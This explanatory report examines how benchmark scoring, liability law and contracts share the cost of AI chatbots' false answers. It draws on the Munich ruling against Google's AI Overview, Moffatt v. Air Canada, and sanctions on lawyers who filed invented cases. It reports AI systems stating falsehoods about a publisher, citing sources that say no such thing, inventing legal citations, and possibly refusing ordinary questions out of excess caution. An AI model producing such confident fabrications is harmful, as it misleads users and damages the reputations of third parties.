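Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a leaderboard would reward a developer for adding a simple self-check. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know". The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a point.

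| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every hundred questions, the check removes 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones that Gemini's users would otherwise have seen. Users benefit overall if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. But the check would lower Gemini's score on an accuracy leaderboard by ten points.

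The researchers repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was one point, the check raised the average score of all four models, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. When there was no penalty, the question included an instruction to make a best guess, and the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for every model. A developer who adopted the procedure would therefore get a higher score under either rule.

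Penalising errors and announcing the penalty have separate effects. A one-point penalty makes the check worthwhile for Gemini even if the question doesn't mention the penalty, because the check then raises the score from 0.43 to 0.52. Announcing the penalty lets the same model guess in one test and abstain in another, so its developer doesn't have to choose between scoring well on accuracy and making fewer errors. The result with no penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure has changed slightly.

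Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. They say a benchmark could instead test whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but scoring different harms is difficult. They also note that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess". Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, which sells models that such benchmarks rank. The experiment shows what a scoring rule would favour, not that any developer has changed a model because of one.

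### Benchmarks that now penalise errors

Some prominent scoreboards have changed since the 2025 review. The composite index from Artificial Analysis, for example, counts the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as well as accuracy. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines 300. With the weights given earlier, it scores 9.75 of the 15 points for this part of the index. If it then guesses at 100 of the questions it had declined, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, its accuracy rises from 60% to 66% but its score falls to 9.54.

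Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is now a stricter test of legal work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, supplied its 120 tasks, such as reviewing a target company's contracts before a takeover. Three models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. Work earns credit only if it meets every criterion and contains no material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader about something substantive.

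| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 0.05 | 11.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark meets more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it ranks tenth. The top models score low for a different reason. Astra for Law averages 0.03 hallucinations per task, which can void at most 3% of its work, so it loses most of its points by occasionally missing a criterion.

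Harvey found in its studies that hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred, so Artificial Analysis added the check. A deployer that knows its customers can thus influence what developers compete on, even without access to their training.

### Who controls, pays for and sees each layer

Besides the developer, at least four other parties affect whether a reader gets a false answer, and each knows something that the others don't.

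| Party | Controls | Pays for | Sees | Seldom sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Training and grading | Weights, hidden states, its own test results | Deployers' private documents, the harm an error does |
| Search provider | The index and the ranking | Collecting and updating pages | Queries and the pages it returned | What the model wrote from them |
| Deployer | Choice of model, prompt, documents, filters, cutoff for abstaining | Model calls, searches, checks, reviewers | Drafts, verdicts, complaints | Training data, hidden states |
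| Verifier vendor | The checking model and its rules | Labelled examples | Claims and evidence that customers send | Errors that its filter passed |
| User | The question, whether to open a source | Time, and often the harm itself | The final answer and its links | Deleted claims, skipped searches |

Developers and deployers share responsibility for self-checking, because a developer can train it into the model and a deployer can add it by calling the model several times. A deployer that runs the two-answer check pays for at least twice as many answers, and a developer that charges by the token earns money from each extra one. Competition gives developers a reason to reduce the need for checking, because a deployer can switch to a model that needs less of it, but only if the deployer can tell which model that is.

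Buyers often can't check vendors' claims themselves. The legal research products in *Hallucination-Free?* were closed systems, so customers had little evidence for judging the vendors' advertising until outsiders tested the products.

### Why sharing the cost can leave an error unfixed

Suppose one kind of error does 10 units of harm on average. The developer could prevent it for 6 units, for instance by changing the model's training, and the deployer could prevent it for 9 with a filter. Whether either acts depends on who has to pay for the harm.

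| Who bears the harm | What happens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | Each faces a loss of 5, which is less than its fix would cost, so neither acts | 10 |
| The deployer, with no contract | The deployer spends 9 on its own fix | 9 |
| The deployer, with a contract | The deployer pays the developer between 6 and 9 for the cheaper fix | 6 |
| The developer | The developer spends 6 | 6 |

The developer acts only if it bears more than 60% of the harm, and the deployer only if it bears more than 90%. So neither acts when the developer's share is between 10% and 60%, a range that includes an equal split.

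Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after a 1982 paper by Bengt Holmström. He proved that when people produce something jointly and others can observe only the joint result, no way of dividing that result among them gives each one a reason to make the efficient effort. One remedy is for an outsider to make every member face the full consequences. For example, a regulator could fine the developer and the deployer 10 each for the error. Each would then rather pay for its own fix than pay the fine, but would prefer the other to act first, and the deployer could still end up spending 9.

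In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more direct rule of putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In the example, that is the developer. A developer can often prevent errors that start in the model more cheaply than anyone else, because one change to training can serve thousands of products.

Whom the law holds responsible matters even if a contract can bring in the cheaper fix, because the deployer has to know that the developer's fix exists and be able to tell afterwards whether it worked. A deployer that has never measured the model's errors separately from its filter's can do neither, and it will probably buy the filter.

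### The case for leaving it to the deployer

The example assumes that everyone knows the harm is 10. A developer usually doesn't, because the same model may run a pub quiz and a hospital's dosing assistant. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this problem in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) by arguing for holding liable the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison.

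The deployer is best placed to prevent many factual errors. It knows what its customers ask and how a mistake would affect them, so it can set a higher confidence cutoff for answers about doses than for answers about opening hours. It may also be the only one able to prevent the error. For example, if a hospital's document collection still contains last year's dosing guide, the developer can't remove it by training the model.

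Making the developer pay for errors in every product could also harm users who face little risk. The developer would have a reason to train its model to be cautious enough for the most dangerous product, and quiz players would then get refusals. Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt would let each deployer choose one that suits its product, but models are still too overconfident at high penalties for this to be dependable.

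Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled the relationship formally in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). A developer brings a model to some level of performance, a specialist in one field improves it, and the two agree beforehand how to share the revenue. Depending on the costs and revenues, the specialist may invest in the model, sell it without improving it, or stay out of the market. Their later paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), adds a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would, because the developer can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Well-chosen standards for both can make each better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

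Neither paper deals with hallucination specifically, and their results depend on the assumed costs. But the results weaken the argument that regulating how models are used is always enough. A deployer may know best how much safety its product needs and still get a worse model because the developer expects the deployer to fix it.

### Two companies answerable for their chatbots' words

The Munich case in 2026 was easier than most because one company held nearly all the roles. In January, when someone typed the name of a German publishing house into Google, the search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, then described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and gave details of its supposed subscription traps. The summary had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it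 cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that a search engine is liable only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court ruled that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, offered advice, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

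Several of the court's reasons concern who could have prevented the error. Only Google can influence the algorithms behind the overview. A search engine cannot easily investigate every page it lists, but Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it draws on, as a groundedness filter does. The publisher could not have sued the linked websites instead, because none of them had made the false statement.

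Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court replied that the overview reads as a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link. The court's view of users seems more realistic than Google's, since people seldom open citations.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual. However, the order is only a preliminary injunction and awards no damages. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher in this case had complained. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that the company would appeal, so a higher court may rule differently.

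Google won a related case four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands and recommended cheaper imitations. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's summary of both cases, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the Berlin court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, partly because the answers used only information from the search results and linked each statement to one of them.

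The two rulings don't conflict, because trademark law and the protection of a company's reputation are different fields. Both give a search company a reason to keep its answers close to their sources. That rewards grounding, but a grounded answer can still be false if it repeats a false web page. Neither ruling depended on an overview of that kind.

The best-known earlier case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a deployer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund. It argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer, and that the correct rule was on its website.

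The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its site and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of it against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot may also not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022. Still, the result fits Calabresi's rule well, because Air Canada ran both the chatbot and the page that contradicted it, and could have compared the two with much less effort than it would take every passenger to do so.

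### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts treat professional users differently. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents, whatever software helped write it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Penalties have since grown, and Voss reports one order of more than $110,000 against two lawyers whose filings contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

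The lawyer is probably the cheapest cost avoider when a cited case doesn't exist, because looking up a case number takes seconds. The argument is weaker when a research product cites a real case for something the case did not decide. Finding that error means reading the judgment, and the vendor, which already has the text in its database, could run a first check with less effort. Sanctions against lawyers give the vendor a reason to do so only if lawyers who have been fined, or fear a fine, start to demand better products.

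### Harm to people, but not lost money

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put new product liability rules into national law. The rules, in Directive 2024/2853, treat software as a product. AI agents are software that carries out tasks such as purchases for a user. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but it won't have to compensate them for purely financial losses.

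The developer can still be liable, because the maker of a defective component can be held responsible alongside the company that sells the finished product. An injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then have to settle their shares between themselves. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These powers matter because an injured user sees only the final answer and could hardly show which layer failed.

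The directive less clearly covers a false answer, because its recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper column advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends a tenfold overdose could count as defective software, or its answer could be treated like the column's advice. Either way, the directive would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or the harm to the Munich publisher's reputation.

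In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved. The centrist parties in the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

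### What developers have to tell deployers

The EU's AI Act deals more with the flow of information than with compensation. The Munich court did not rely on it for that reason, noting that the Act only lets people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they have under other laws.

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The required contents include the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and information on its training data. They don't include an error rate, so a developer can probably comply without saying how often its model makes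 things up.

The Act sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and access to essential services. Sellers of these systems must supply instructions that state the level of accuracy and the known circumstances that may reduce it. A deployer needs this information to choose between a better model and a better filter. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the main duties for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned, but it does little to help them find a wrong answer.

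### What contracts leave to the customer

Developers' standard terms mostly shift the risk of false answers to their customers. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, users may not treat an answer as their only source of truth, and the company limits its liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Under Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025, business customers were responsible for judging whether outputs suited their purpose and for checking factual claims before relying on them. Banks also shift the risk to their customers. At JPMorgan, clients bear any losses from the bank's AI agent, according to ActuIA.

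These terms bind only the parties to them. The publisher in Munich had no contract with Google that could limit its rights, and the new EU directive forbids companies from excluding liability under it in contracts with injured people. Between companies, though, a liability cap of one year's fees could leave a deployer paying for most of a large loss, even if the model caused it.

Developers can accept risk when customers demand it, as copyright shows. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against claims that its AI tools' output infringed copyright, as long as the customers kept its built-in filters switched on. This gave Microsoft a reason to reduce infringement in its models, and customers a reason to keep using the filters, a layer that only they could switch off.

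A similar promise for factual errors could lead to the cheaper fix from the example, but it would be harder to write because a wrong answer may come from the customer's own documents or prompt. A customer who was fully covered for errors would also have less reason to maintain either. A narrower promise might work, such as that a model will misreport no more than 1% of claims when it has the right document. Both sides could test that on an agreed set of documents.

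### Changes in behaviour so far

There is little direct evidence that any of these rules has made chatbots more accurate. The best-documented change is small. The Munich publisher complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced much the same accusations. By the hearing in April, the overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. The ruling did not cause the change, which came before the judgment, though the complaint or the pending lawsuit may have.

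The court did not accept the change as sufficient. According to SKW Schwarz, it reasoned that the system could generate similar claims again at any time. If that view survives the appeal, correcting single answers after a complaint probably won't protect a company, so it would have a stronger reason to fix the layer that produced them. But Google could also respond by showing fewer overviews about companies, which would lower its legal risk without making the remaining ones more accurate. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had offered nothing to support this.

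It is unclear whether fines have made lawyers more careful with AI. Voss cites a public tracker that counted 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, even though judges had been imposing fines since 2023. The count could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful, because far more lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases. The share of AI-assisted filings with an invented case would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it while most lawyers don't disclose their use of AI.

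Suppliers can also be penalized for errors without a court, through refunds and damage to their reputation. Voss also reports that Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report worth about A$440,000 after readers found invented references in it. This shows that a customer can get money back from a supplier, but not that the supplier's later reports contain fewer errors.

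The documented effect of benchmark penalties is within a test, where models abstain more when the question states a higher penalty for errors. Some developers' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have fallen since it began to penalise errors, but those developers were also responding to customers and improving their training in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is still high, which suggests that the penalty is not decisive for every developer.

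The German ruling allows a better test. Researchers could put the same questions about companies to Google in Germany and in Austria, where the language is the same but the judgment doesn't apply, and compare the share of claims that are false and the share of searches that return an overview. They would have to start before the appeal is decided. If Google changed its system everywhere at once, the results in the two countries would be similar, and only a comparison over time could show an effect.
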